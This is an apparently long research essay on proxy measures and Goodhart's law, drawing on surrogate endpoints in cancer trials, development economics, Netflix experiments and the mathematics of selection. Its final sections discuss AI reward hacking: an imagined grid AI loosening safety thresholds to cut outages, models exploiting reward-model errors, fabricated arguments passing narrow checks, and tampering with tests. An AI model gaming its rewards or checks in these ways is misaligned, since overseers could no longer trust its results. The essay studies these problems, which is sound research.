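Tying pay to a measure makes the problem worse but isn't necessary for it. *Surrogation* reports an experiment in which managers acted as if a measure were the strategy merely because the measure was present. The paper also supports the theory that making this mistake takes less mental effort than avoiding it. *An fMRI Investigation of the Neurocognitive Processing of Measures and Strategic Objectives* found that brain regions more active for concrete words than for abstract ones were also more active for phrases about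 measures than for phrases about strategy. NC State ERM Initiative's *Preventing Metrics from Replacing Your Strategy* advises companies to loosen the link between measures and pay, but doing so may only reduce surrogation, not end it.

These experiments are a problem for people who recommend following a proxy on purpose. The benefits office follows its rule because someone compared 120 mistakes with 130. Managers who confuse a measure with a strategy have made no such comparison, and they no longer see a reason to make one. Their confusion does less harm if someone else in the company is still checking the measure against the strategy.

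In *Value Capture*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2024) describes how something similar can happen to personal values. In value capture, a person has rich or still-developing values, meets a simplified version of them, such as a score or ranking, and lets it take over their decisions without adapting it to their own situation. In one of his examples, a couple who wore Fitbits, which count steps, refused to go to the opera while on holiday with a friend because it didn't involve enough steps.

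Nguyen also discusses a study by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder of how a magazine's rankings affected US law schools. Before the rankings, schools pursued different aims, such as legal research or serving under-represented groups, and applicants had to think about what they wanted from a legal career. Afterwards, most applicants seemed to care directly about getting into the highest-ranked school. Some had a practical reason to care about rank, because employers did, but Nguyen thinks many simply adopted the ranking as their own standard.

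Nguyen doesn't claim that value capture is always wrong. It can make people's aims clearer and motivate them to exercise, and they often choose it freely. His main concern is that the new value fits them less well. When he took up rock climbing, he first tried to complete harder and harder climbs, as many beginners do, and was miserable. He then looked for elegant climbs that he could do with control, and began to enjoy himself. Someone who treated the difficulty scale as the whole point of climbing would have had no reason to change.

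This drawback doesn't appear in the calculation for the benefits office, where everyone was assumed to agree about which claims were valid. A standard rule can reduce mistakes about a shared goal, but when people have different goals, it will serve some of them badly even if they all follow it perfectly.

### Reviewing the rule

Nguyen thinks people can use a simple target without being captured by it. Someone might aim for a number of steps each day, then check after a few months whether they feel better and move more easily, and change the target if they don't. On ordinary days, they can follow the step count as unthinkingly as an examiner follows the driving age. People can therefore get much of the benefit of an entrenched rule while regularly reviewing whether it still serves its purpose.

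Without a review, a good rule can become a bad one without anyone noticing. Suppose the benefits office's rule leads to 120 mistakes per 1,000 claims in its first year, and the number rises by 10 each year as medical treatments change. Judging every claim on its merits would lead to 130 mistakes if skilled assessors handled half the claims. By the third year the rule leads to 140, but assessors who only apply the rule won't notice the change. The office could find out by having experts examine a random sample of claims in full.

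People should set the date of the review in advance, because those who most need a review may not think to do one. Nguyen has heard many people say that they bought a Fitbit to become healthier or happier, and realized years later that they had forgotten that aim. Warning people about a proxy's limits at the start may not be enough. Nguyen cites the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry's account of the Human Development Index, a United Nations ranking of countries by quality of life. The committee behind the index published a long report saying that the ranking was a gross oversimplification. Governments largely ignored the report and competed for higher positions, even though these brought no concrete reward.

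Deciding who should carry out the review is harder. Schauer distinguishes the power to revise a rule from the job of applying it, and wouldn't want every police officer to have both. But people who have a say in what they pursue seem less likely to lose sight of it. *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems* found that managers who helped to select a strategy were less likely to confuse it with its measures. UNSW BusinessThink's *How organisations can tackle unconscious bias in decision-making* describes an experiment in which letting managers modify their measures reduced surrogation and improved their decisions about investing in innovation, particularly when business conditions changed quickly.

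The benefits office could get some of both advantages by having assessors report claims that the rule seems to get wrong but still decide them by the rule. Once a year, experts could examine the reported claims along with the random sample, and the office could change the rule for everyone if the assessors were usually right. People whose claims it wrongly refused in the meantime would go without benefits unless it also reopened their cases. If it took ten years to find out whether a claim was valid, a yearly review could show only how well the rule had worked for people who applied ten years earlier.

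## How often proxies prove wrong once the goal is measured

Researchers in cancer medicine, development economics and online business have compared proxy results with later measurements of the goal. Their findings differ widely, and much of the difference comes from what each field counts as a right answer. About a third of the confirmatory trials of cancer drugs showed a survival benefit. For anti-poverty programmes, a surrogate index gave about half the true long-run effect on average. At Netflix, two weeks of data led to the same conclusion as two months in about 95 per cent of cases.

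### Cancer drugs after accelerated approval

Between 1992 and 2022, the FDA gave accelerated approval to 166 uses of cancer drugs. According to Tibau and colleagues, 102 of these had moved to regular approval by August 2024, 30 had left the market and 34 were still waiting for an outcome. For 86 of the 102, the main endpoint of the first trial was response rate, the share of patients whose tumours shrink substantially. More than two-thirds of the first trials had no control group.

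The confirmatory trials showed a significant survival benefit for 34 of the 102 uses. Only 35 trials reported on quality of life, and 14 of those showed a significant improvement. Since one trial can show both, the trials showed at least one of these benefits for between 34 and 48 of the 102 uses.

The 102 uses are only those that passed, so they make the proxy look better than it was. If none of the 30 withdrawn uses lengthened life, including them lowers the share with a survival benefit from 33 to 26 per cent. The final share for all 166 could be between 20 and 41 per cent, depending on the results for the 34 undecided uses.

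### Olaparib

In December 2014 the FDA approved olaparib for some patients with ovarian cancer and an inherited BRCA mutation. The approval relied on the response rate among 137 patients, with no control group (Zettler, 2025, *Assessment of Objective Response Rate by Investigator vs. Blinded Independent Central Review*). The confirmatory trial, SOLO-3, then randomly assigned 266 patients to olaparib or chemotherapy.

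At first the trial seemed to support the approval. *Ovarian Cancer Treatments Strategy* reports that tumours responded in 72 per cent of patients on olaparib and 51 per cent of those on chemotherapy. Patients on olaparib typically went 13.4 months before their cancer progressed or they died, compared with 9.2 months on chemotherapy. But later survival data suggested that olaparib shortened the lives of patients who had already had at least three courses of chemotherapy, and the company withdrew the drug for this use. *BRCA and Beyond* reports that rucaparib, a drug of the same class, also delayed progression in heavily treated patients but worsened their survival.

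Olaparib did much better in SOLO1, a trial in newly diagnosed patients whose cancer had already responded to chemotherapy. It cut the rate of progression or death by 67 per cent and the death rate by 45 per cent, according to *Twelve ESMO Congress 2022 breakthroughs*. Both trials tested the same drug with the same proxy in patients with BRCA mutations, yet delayed progression predicted survival well early in the disease but poorly late in it.

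### Why a missing survival benefit is not proof of failure

Olaparib is a clear failure because survival was worse with the drug. Most of the 68 confirmatory trials without a significant survival benefit are harder to interpret.

A trial can miss a real survival benefit because too few patients die during it. If a drug cuts the death rate by a fifth and 200 patients die before the analysis, the chance of a statistically significant result is about 35 per cent. Raising that chance to 80 per cent would take about 630 deaths. Many confirmatory trials don't have survival as their main endpoint. *Spending by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services* found that for 23 of 38 drugs with accelerated approval, the main endpoint of every confirmatory trial was another surrogate.

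Patients in the control group may also get the drug, or a similar one, once their cancer progresses. *Maintenance Treatment of Newly Diagnosed Advanced Ovarian Cancer* warned that this could distort the survival results of SOLO1, a trial of olaparib in which 44.3 per cent of the placebo group eventually took a drug of the same class. Suppose a drug adds 10 months of life whenever a patient takes it. If 44.3 per cent of the control group take it later and benefit just as much, the trial will show a gain of only 10 − 4.4 = 5.6 months. SOLO1 still found a large benefit, but it could have missed a smaller one.

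A failed trial may not settle whether a drug works. *US Food and Drug Administration Accelerated Approval Program for Nononcology Drug Indications* reports that 9 of 86 required trials of drugs for diseases other than cancer failed to confirm a benefit. Those nine trials covered eight uses, and other trials later confirmed the benefit for three of them. Drugs can also be withdrawn for reasons other than a failed trial. Jamal, Sahvan and colleagues (2025) describe three withdrawals in *Evaluating Food and Drug Administration approved gastrointestinal cancer drugs*. The makers of nivolumab and pembrolizumab withdrew one use of each drug after negative trials, but the maker of infigratinib withdrew it because of difficulty enrolling patients in the confirmatory trials.

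Jamal and colleagues also examined the 67 trials behind approvals for gastrointestinal cancers since 2006. Of the 28 that used a surrogate endpoint, 11 showed longer survival, and the difference was significant in 7 (25 per cent of the 28). But 12 of the 67 trials had no control group, so they could not have shown whether the drug lengthened life. If all 12 were among the 28, survival improved significantly in 7 of the 16 controlled trials, or 44 per cent.

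Sometimes the proxy is measured wrongly. In three trials, everolimus seemed to delay progression but did not lengthen survival. Jamal and colleagues point out that 35 per cent of patients on everolimus in these trials dropped out of the progression analysis early, compared with 20 per cent of the control group. If side effects drove out patients whose cancer was about to progress, the drug would have looked better at delaying progression than it was. Response rates seem less prone to measurement error. Zettler compared trial doctors' assessments of response with independent reviewers' for 20 recent approvals, and found a correlation of 0.96 and no significant difference overall. Misread scans are thus unlikely to explain why response rates so often fail to predict survival.

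All these figures are for drugs that did well on the proxy. Drugs that hardly shrink tumours rarely reach a large survival trial, so nobody knows how many of them would have lengthened patients' lives.

### Nine long-run trials of development programmes

Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023), in *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, tested the surrogate index on nine randomized trials that followed people for 5 to 20 years. The programmes included cash transfers in Mexico, deworming pills in Kenya and psychotherapy for depressed mothers in Pakistan. For each trial, they set aside the long-run outcomes, predicted them from earlier surveys, and compared the effect on the predictions with the effect the trial had found. They built each index from the trial's own control group, which made the test easier than most real uses, where the people in the older records may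 differ from those in the new programme.

They divided each effect by the outcome's standard deviation in the control group so that they could compare outcomes as different as income and depression. On this scale the average true effect was 0.105, and their preferred version of the index underestimated it by 0.050 on average. If yearly incomes had a standard deviation of 1,000 dollars, a programme that raised them by 105 dollars would appear to raise them by only 55. All ten versions they tried, from a regression on one proxy to machine learning, gave estimates that were too low on average.

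Their main explanation is that the index misses some of the ways the programmes help, such as any effect of deworming on children's social skills. This makes the estimate too low whenever the missed effects have the same sign as the recorded ones.

They also suggest that the index is flawed because it pulls people's predicted outcomes towards the average. This explanation is weaker, because even a perfect index would do this, since it can't predict luck. If luck accounts for half the variation in income, people who earn 1,000 dollars more than average will have predictions only 500 dollars above average. But luck is equally common in the treatment and control groups, so this doesn't bias the difference between them.

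Better predictions did not lead to better estimates of the programmes' effects. The correlation between predicted and actual outcomes ranged from 0.016 to 0.92, and Bernard and colleagues found no relation between this correlation and the size of the bias. For example, a family's wealth may predict a child's future income very well, but it doesn't help evaluate a deworming pill that doesn't change that wealth. The bias also seemed to be larger for complicated programmes (0.093) than for simple ones (0.016), though with only 16 programmes this could be chance.

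Bernard and colleagues suggest treating the index as a lower bound on a programme's benefit, which may be reasonable for an average over many programmes but is risky for a single one. The bias had a standard deviation of 0.089 across cases. If the bias follows a bell curve, the index overstates the benefit about 29 per cent of the time, even without sampling error.

Other work also suggests that the direction of the error depends on the case. Hung and Chen found that the standard index greatly underestimated the effects of the Job Corps training programme. They suspect that trainees gave up early earnings in return for faster growth later. More able people tend to earn more both early and later, so the index treated low early earnings as a sign of low later earnings. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes how hidden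 factors like ability can instead make estimates too high.

### When the index is more accurate than the trial

The index has one clear advantage, which is that its standard errors were only 52 per cent as large as those of the long-run trials on average. By the bias and variance rule, if the direct estimate has a standard error of *s*, the index has the lower squared error when

0.05² + (0.52*s*)² < *s*².

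The index would be more accurate than the actual long-run results when the standard error *s* is greater than about 0.06. In a simple trial that randomly assigns individuals, that means fewer than about 580 people in each group.

However, this calculation assumes that the index is always 0.05 too low. The bias varies, and large errors in either direction add to the squared error, so the average squared bias is 0.05² + 0.089², or about 0.102². Using that figure raises the break-even standard error to about 0.12, which corresponds to about 140 people in each group. A trial that small would be unlikely to detect the average effect of 0.105, so the index is more accurate only when the direct estimate is very imprecise.

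A researcher who expects a new programme to resemble these nine trials could add 0.05 to the index's estimate. This removes the average error but not the variation, and the break-even standard error falls only to about 0.10.

The rule also compares the two estimates as if they arrived together. The index might be available ten years earlier, and a ministry might prefer a rough estimate now to a good one in ten years. Whether the error matters depends on the decision. If the ministry will fund any programme that does some good, an estimate of half the true effect leads to the right choice. If a programme needs an effect of at least 0.08 to justify its cost, the average programme, with a true effect of 0.105, would deserve funding but be rejected on an estimate of 0.055.

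### Two weeks and two months at Netflix

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, asked whether Netflix could shorten its experiments. They used 200 tests that compared 1,098 variations of its personalization algorithms with the existing version. The goal was a metric's average daily value over 63 days, and the surrogate index predicted it from the same metric over the first 14. They report that the index and the 63-day measurement led to the same statistical conclusion about 95 per cent of the time.

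That figure needs some care because about 79 per cent of the variations had no significant effect in the two-month data, so always answering "no significant effect" would have been right 79 per cent of the time. The index showed no significant effect for about 86.5 per cent. If both shares are correct, the two methods can't have agreed on more than 92.5 per cent of the variations.

The results for launches are more informative. Of every 100 variations that the company would have launched on the two-month data, it would also have launched 65 using the index. It would have launched about 17 others using the index as well. None of the variations it would have launched using the index had a significantly negative effect in the two-month data. Some of the disagreement was due to chance errors in the two-month results, but some of the agreement was due to shared sampling error, because both estimates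 came from the same customers.

Zhang and colleagues think the shorter tests are still worthwhile. Netflix would have to run about 53 per cent more tests to make up for the missed launches, and a two-week cycle could allow up to four times as many. This assumes that the company has enough good ideas to test and that extra tests cost little.

### Reversals on online platforms

Sigerson and colleagues (August 2026) report the views of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and 4 universities, who met for a day to discuss experiments like these. Most thought that a change rarely has opposite effects in the short and long run. Microsoft researchers, for example, had looked for an experiment in which a significant effect later became significant in the opposite direction, and found none.

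But the paper also describes some clear reversals:

- Facebook turned off some of its safeguards against low-quality posts, such as clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month they were more active than other users by most measures. After two years they were less active.
- Facebook also tried sending people only the most relevant notifications. They spent less time on the site at first, but more after a year.
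- YouTube made "trashy" and tabloid-style videos less prominent. Watch time was down by 0.5 per cent after three weeks, but had risen above the comparison group's by three months.

All three changes affected the quality of what people saw. The experts also expect reversals when game makers push players hard to spend money, and in some pricing experiments. A company could therefore identify many risky cases in advance and test them longer.

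In an experiment by the music service Pandora on how many advertisements to play, the effects after a year could be more than double those after two months. The early results had the right direction, but a company that used them to decide how much advertising was worth the lost listeners could have got the answer badly wrong. When researchers tried to estimate the long-term effects without using the random assignment, several standard methods were biased, and some estimates had the wrong sign.

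### Why the fields differ

The 33 per cent for cancer drugs and the 95 per cent for Netflix measure different things. The cancer figure is the share of approved treatments that later showed a significant benefit. The equivalent figure for Netflix is 79 per cent, because 65 of every 82 variations that passed on the index also passed the two-month test. Netflix's proxy still does much better, but the gap is 46 percentage points rather than 62.

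One reason is that Netflix's proxy, like the one for the Californian job programme, is an early part of its goal. The first 14 days make up 22 per cent of the 63. Tumour shrinkage isn't part of survival. Sigerson and colleagues say it is often hard to find a better proxy than the short-run version of the goal.

It is also easier for a proxy to lead to the same decision as the goal than to estimate the effect accurately. An index that always gave half the true effect would still have the right sign every time. The workshop participants generally judged proxies by whether they led to the same decision, which the paper acknowledges may be a less demanding standard. Bernard and colleagues judged them by the size of the error.

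The treatments also differ. A small change to a recommendation algorithm usually resembles hundreds of earlier changes, while a new cancer drug is more like the launch of a new product. The workshop participants said that the short-run version of the goal can be a poor guide for such launches.

None of the three fields has a representative sample of long trials. Bernard and colleagues note that researchers tend to return years later to programmes that had large early effects and seemed likely to last, so the index could do worse on ordinary programmes. Online companies tend to stop tests early when the results are extreme. A list of striking cases and a poll of experts are both weak ways to estimate how often reversals happen. The workshop experts thought that published cases exaggerate the rate, because reversals are interesting, but they admitted that systematic public evidence is scarce.

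### What the results support, and what would settle the dispute

The nine trials support one central claim of the view that a proxy must carry the whole effect. Predicting people's outcomes well did not help the index estimate what a programme would change, and the bias most likely came from effects that bypassed the proxies. Netflix's index would probably fail this strict standard too, since a change to an algorithm keeps affecting people after the first two weeks, yet none of the changes approved using it had a significantly negative effect.

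People who rely on a record of past trials can point out that the failures occur in groups. Two drugs of the same class failed in heavily treated ovarian cancer, and the reversals at Facebook and YouTube came from changes to the quality of content. A record of all cancer drugs or all algorithm changes would have hidden both patterns, so the evidence favours narrower records.

A low success rate doesn't refute the view that a proxy need only improve the decision. In the earlier example, early use of a drug was worthwhile if the drug had more than a 25 per cent chance of working. The 33 per cent success rate exceeds that threshold, as does the 26 per cent rate that includes withdrawals, though barely. But both are below the 36 per cent threshold that allows for effective drugs spending less time in the early period. Deciding whether early use is worthwhile therefore requires good estimates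 of benefits and harms as well as a count of successes. The large total of life-years gained from a few drugs shows how much those benefits and harms can vary.

Netflix has tested this last view fairly directly. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) describes how the company used 123 past tests to estimate how much different rules for launching changes would have raised its long-term metric in total. Netflix adopted a new proxy as a result. In this kind of comparison, a proxy's score depends on the value of the decisions it leads to, so a proxy that is often slightly wrong can beat one that is occasionally disastrous.

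A similar comparison could help settle the wider dispute. The three views lead to the same decision on many treatments, so the most useful cases are treatments that would pass one standard and fail another. Researchers could record in advance which treatments pass each standard, follow all the treatments until they can measure the goal, and add up the benefits and harms in the disputed cases. If treatments that pass only the lenient standard do more harm than good overall, the stricter standard is worth the delays it causes.

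Online companies are in the best position to measure how often proxies prove wrong. They could choose some of their short tests at random, including tests of changes that looked bad, and run them for a year. They would need many tests, because even if 100 showed no reversals, the true rate could still be as high as 3 per cent. Each test would also have to be large enough to show whether the proxy had failed. Chen's check for bias usually missed it in an email campaign with 64,000 customers but detected it in an advertising experiment with 14 million users.

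In medicine, researchers can't ethically give patients a drug that looks useless to find out whether the proxy was wrong. They could still learn more from approved drugs by making survival or quality of life the main endpoint of confirmatory trials, and by recording which control patients later take a similar drug. *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* notes recent concern that many confirmatory trials still rely on surrogate measures. A drug can then pass both its initial and confirmatory trials without anyone finding out whether it helps patients live longer or better.

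## Whether a proxy remains reliable when it is optimized

The comparisons from cancer medicine, development economics and online business covered treatments that somebody already had a reason to try. A proxy is harder to rely on when people or AI systems search a huge range of options for whatever scores highest, because some of those options will score well for reasons unrelated to the goal.

The best-known remark about this problem is the economist Charles Goodhart's comment that a pattern in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He made it in a 1975 speech at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference, and Radix UK's *Goodhart's Law and the multiple covid cock-ups* describes the speech as fairly dry econometrics. In the early 1970s, central banks had begun to set targets for the money supply to control inflation. Each bank tended to choose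 the measure of money that had so far had the most stable relationship with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down.

*Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account, calls the law a throwaway line based on limited observation. The oil shock and other upheavals would have weakened some relationships anyway, but the breakdowns seemed worst for the measures that banks had chosen as targets. Chance could explain part of this, because the relationship that looks most stable probably looks that way partly by luck. But chance alone should later leave it about as unstable as the others, not more so. The paper's explanation is that people change their behaviour when the authorities change how they control them. Authorities that have set a target also want to show that they have met it.

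### Four mechanisms

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which optimizing a proxy can weaken its connection to the goal:

- **Regressional.** Options with the highest scores tend to have lucky errors. Height goes with skill at basketball, but the very tallest players are unlikely to be the very best, as Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, points out.
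- **Extremal.** The relationship changes at extreme values. An instrument may read too low when the wind is stronger than it was built for, so its readings stop predicting damage.
- **Causal.** The person using the proxy intervenes in a way that breaks the connection. A teacher who raises pupils' marks without teaching them anything makes the marks less informative.
- **Adversarial.** Someone with other aims exploits the proxy. In a story from colonial India that may not be true, officials paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money.

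Regressional and extremal effects can occur when someone merely chooses among existing options. Causal effects require an intervention, and adversarial effects require a second party. Every imperfect proxy produces a regressional effect, but it is often harmless.

### What selection does to the goal

Suppose that a proxy equals the goal plus an independent error, and that both are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. An option scores 4. The goal and the error have the same distribution, so on average each accounts for half of the score, and the expected goal value is 2. More generally,

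expected goal = score × variance of goal / (variance of goal + variance of error).

If the error had a variance of 3, the expected goal value would be only 1.

An option that scores 4 on the proxy has an expected goal value of only 2, but one that scores 6 has an expected goal value of 3, so the higher-scoring option is still the better choice. Choosing from more options also helps. The option with the highest proxy score out of 100 has an expected goal value of about 1.8, and the highest out of 10,000 has about 2.7.

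This proxy's correlation with the goal is 0.71 across all options but only 0.30 among the top 1 per cent of scores, so someone who studies only those top options could easily underrate it. Their average goal value is 1.9, compared with 0 for all options. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that, for normal distributions, the correlation among the top options falls towards zero, though very slowly. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) calls this case "benign" because the expected goal keeps rising, and shows that it can remain benign when the error is correlated with the goal. If the error and the goal are jointly normal, a proxy that is positively correlated with the goal before selection stays useful however strong the selection is.

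### When large errors are common

The normal distribution makes large errors extremely rare. To see why this matters, suppose that half of all options have a goal value of 0 and half have a value of 2, so an option chosen at random is worth 1 on average. The table gives an option's expected goal value, given its proxy score, for three kinds of error.

| Distribution of the error | Score of 4 | Score of 10 | Score of 100 |
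|---|---|---|---|
| Normal (mean 0, variance 1) | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Exponential (mean 1) | 1.76 | 1.76 | 1.76 |
| Power law (density proportional to 1/*x*⁴, from *x* = 1) | 1.88 | 1.42 | 1.04 |

A good option with a true value of 2 scores 4 if its error is 2, while a bad option with a true value of 0 scores 4 only if its error is 4. With normal errors, an error of 4 is about 400 times less likely than an error of 2, so an option that scores 4 is almost certainly good. With exponential errors, the larger error is 7.4 times less likely whether the score is 4 or 100, so selecting for higher scores doesn't make the option more likely to be good. With power-law errors, an error of 100 is almost as likely as one of 98, so a score of 100 is hardly any evidence that the option is good. Insisting on a score of 100 then gives worse results than accepting a score of 4.

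El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove results of this kind for several distributions. When the goal has a heavier tail than the error, meaning that extreme values of the goal are more common than extreme errors, the proxy remains excellent even under extreme selection. When the error has a much heavier tail than the goal, the proxy and the goal become negatively correlated among the top options. From one such case they draw a rough warning against selecting a smaller share of options than √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the proxy's overall correlation with the goal. That minimum share is about half the options if ρ is 0.9, and still 14 per cent if ρ is 0.99. But the point of failure varies a great deal, and in another of their examples the proxy began to fail only when selection reached about one option in four million.

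The outcome can be worse than choosing at random if bad options have larger errors. In the power-law case, if errors are twice as large for the options worth 0, the expected goal value falls towards 0.22 as the score rises. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that if the goal has no lowest value, such selection can lower its value without limit. Majka and El-Mhamdi add an example in which the goal value falls *faster* when the error has a lighter tail, so knowing the tail isn't enough if the error depends on the goal.

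El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulate a system that recommends content to a user. Their proxy underestimates how quickly the user gets addicted to the content. Across 100,000 versions of the system, the correlation between the proxy and the user's true satisfaction was 0.8. The version with the highest proxy score had a true score of 986, while the best version had 56,539. The simulation shows that a correlation of 0.8 doesn't guarantee that the version with the highest proxy score will have a high true score, though they say that such a simple model is not compelling evidence about real systems.

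### Rewarding only the measurable task

A proxy can do harm even when it measures one part of the goal perfectly. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies a worker who has several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. Rewarding the measurable tasks makes the worker put more effort into them, but some of that effort is taken from the other tasks.

Suppose a bonus for test scores leads a teacher to spend 10 more hours a month on exam technique and 8 fewer on class discussion. The school gains only if an hour of discussion is worth less than 1.25 hours of exam technique. If an hour of discussion is worth 2 hours of exam technique, the school gains 10 hours of exam technique but loses the equivalent of 16, so it would have been better off without the bonus even if the bonus had been free.

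Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that when a measurable task competes for a worker's attention with one that is hard to measure, the reward for the measurable task should be weaker, and sometimes a fixed salary is best. This conclusion depends on people doing some of the unmeasured work without a bonus. If teachers never held discussions anyway, a bonus for test scores would not displace any, and if discussions raised test scores, the bonus would encourage them. An employer can also divide the work so that one person does the measurable tasks and another does the rest.

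### Attributes that the proxy leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) describes a similar problem without a worker or a salary. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* explains and then criticises their model.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model a world with several attributes, each with a lowest possible level. The true value depends on all of them, but the proxy includes only some. Raising any attribute uses up a shared resource, such as money or time. They prove that when the proxy reaches its maximum, every attribute it leaves out is at its lowest level. If one were higher, the optimizer could lower it and spend what it saved on an attribute that the proxy includes. That would raise the proxy, so it can't have been at its maximum.

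In Neth's example the attributes are happiness (*x*) and beauty (*y*), and the true value is *x* + *y*. The available resources require that

2^*x* + 2^*y* ≤ 20.

The best possible state has about 3.32 each of happiness and beauty, for a total of 6.64. Suppose that the world starts with 3 of each, a total of 6, and an optimizer maximizes happiness alone. It can first use the spare resources to raise happiness to 3.58, which increases the total to 6.58. After that, any further increase in happiness reduces beauty. The optimizer ends with 4.25 happiness and no beauty, for a total of 4.25.

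Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell identify a mathematical condition under which optimizing a proxy must eventually reduce the true value without limit, provided that the attributes the proxy omits can get bad enough. Neth objects that they may not be able to. If the world starts with 2 units each of happiness and beauty, maximizing happiness raises the total from 4 to 4.25, because beauty can't go below zero. Neth also objects that the condition excludes any measure of value with a lower limit, although maximizing a proxy can do harm under such a measure too.

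Neth proposes a different condition, Actual Balance. It holds when some attribute that the proxy omits is now above its lowest level, and every possible state with that attribute at its lowest level would be worse than the present. Under this condition, maximizing the proxy eventually makes things worse than they are now. The example satisfies the condition if the world starts with 3 of each, but not with 2 of each.

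Neth finds the condition plausible and thinks it helps explain why value capture is often bad. He concludes that anyone who makes decisions by maximizing something faces a dilemma, because the full list of what matters is too complicated to write down and a shorter list will eventually fail. The theorem concerns the end of the process, and Neth accepts that a proxy can improve things before then. The condition is also less plausible when things are going badly. For example, a field hospital in an epidemic may do better to maximize survival and ignore comfort than to carry on as it is.

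### A proxy for a weaker optimizer

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue that a proxy that is useful with a weak optimizer can be disastrous with a strong one. They imagine an AI system that manages an electricity grid's software and is rewarded for reducing outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so a capable system could loosen the safety thresholds that trigger them. This would reduce the number of outages but raise the risk of a catastrophic blackout.

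They estimate how much information about people's preferences a proxy would need to make a very capable system safe:

bits of information ≥ *D* / *p*.

Here *p* is the greatest chance that a capable system could bring about any one particular outcome, averaged over the situations it might face. *D* is larger when an acceptable result is much better than what a system would achieve by pursuing an arbitrary objective. If the best outcome is worth 1, an acceptable result 0.5 and the result of pursuing an arbitrary objective about 0.01, then *D* is about 2.3 bits. If *p* is one in a million, the designer has to supply at least 2.3 million bits. The number is large because the designer doesn't know which outcomes will be possible and so has to cover a great many.

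The calculation assumes that the values of different outcomes are unrelated, so learning that one blackout is bad reveals nothing about a similar blackout. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption by grouping similar outcomes, but they still treat the groups as unrelated. People's preferences probably have more structure than that, which would reduce the information needed.

Their more encouraging result, "Goldilocks' Law", concerns a system that stays close to a harmless starting policy. However tight the limit on the information a proxy can contain, some proxy within that limit will improve on the starting policy if the pressure to maximize it is weak enough. The only requirement is that the available starting policies sometimes differ in value. Under weak pressure, the system takes high-scoring actions slightly more often, which helps if those actions are better than average. Under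 strong pressure, it concentrates on the few actions with the highest scores, which may be those whose scores most overstate their value.

The theorem shows that a safe level of optimization exists, but not how to find it. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, and that general-purpose AI therefore needs a limit on optimization. They also think severe failure is plausibly the default. The mathematics doesn't establish this, because there is no breaking point when errors are normally distributed. Their stronger point is that developers who keep optimizing are assuming their proxy's errors are of a favourable kind without having shown it.

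### How general the problem is

John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Dead Rats, Dopamine, Performance Metrics, and Peacock Tails* that in brains, markets and evolution alike, whenever a system rewards or selects by an imperfect proxy, a pressure pushes the proxy further from the goal. They add that the failure is often only partial, because other forces resist it.

It is hard to see what evidence would count against this claim, because any failure of a proxy can be attributed to strong pressure and any success to something that resisted it. The selection calculation also shows that a proxy can lead to better choices even as it becomes a worse guide to the differences among the chosen options. *Dynamic diversity is the answer to proxy failure*, a commentary published with the article, argues that a varied and changing population of agents reduces proxy failure. If so, how far a proxy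 fails depends on how a system is organised as well as how hard it optimizes.

### Evidence from training AI systems

AI developers often train a "reward model" to predict which answers people will prefer, and then train a language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023), Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a large reward model in place of human judgement, because asking people to judge every answer would have been too expensive. They trained smaller reward models to imitate the large one, then optimized answers against the smaller models. The large model's scores for these answers rose at first and later fell.

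When they generated many answers and kept the one with the highest proxy score, the gain in the large model's score roughly followed the formula

gain = *d*(α − β*d*),

where *d* measures how far the chosen answers had moved from the original model's usual answers, and α and β depend on the reward model. The gain is greatest when *d* is α/2β. By the formula, it is gone at twice that distance. The models in this study are now very old, and the "true" score was itself a proxy for what people want, but the rise and fall has shaped most later work.

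Developers usually try to prevent the fall by penalizing a model for moving too far from its original behaviour. They measure the distance by KL divergence, which is large when the new model often gives answers that the old one would almost never have given. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that this penalty can fail if the reward has a heavy tail. Suppose that the original model's chance of getting a reward above *t* is 1/*t*³. A new model behaves like the old one 99 per cent of the time and otherwise gives only answers with rewards above 1,000, in the same proportions as the old model would. Those rewards average 1,500, so the new model's average reward rises by about 15, while its KL divergence is only about 0.15. If it instead gives answers with rewards above a million once in 100,000 times, the average rises by the same amount and the divergence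 is about 0.0003. The penalty hardly discourages this, and the extra reward may come entirely from errors in the reward.

Kwa and colleagues then tested two reward models for heavy tails. They scored 30,000 random strings of text and 16,000 answers from a language model, and also searched for inputs with unusually high rewards. The rewards looked mostly light-tailed. Using the best input from the search 1 per cent of the time would have raised the average reward by only 0.026, for a divergence of 13.35. This is reassuring about those two models, but light-tailed errors guarantee good results only if they are also independent of the goal, and Kwa and colleagues think they probably aren't. The fall that Gao and colleagues observed also suggests that they aren't, because the true score should have kept rising if the errors were independent and light-tailed.

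More recent systems often get their rewards from automatic checks, such as whether a program passes its tests. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that these checks are objective but narrow. If a check looks only at the final answer, a sound proof and a fabricated argument can earn the same reward. They distinguish this problem from exploiting surface features such as length, manipulating the judge, and tampering with the tests themselves.

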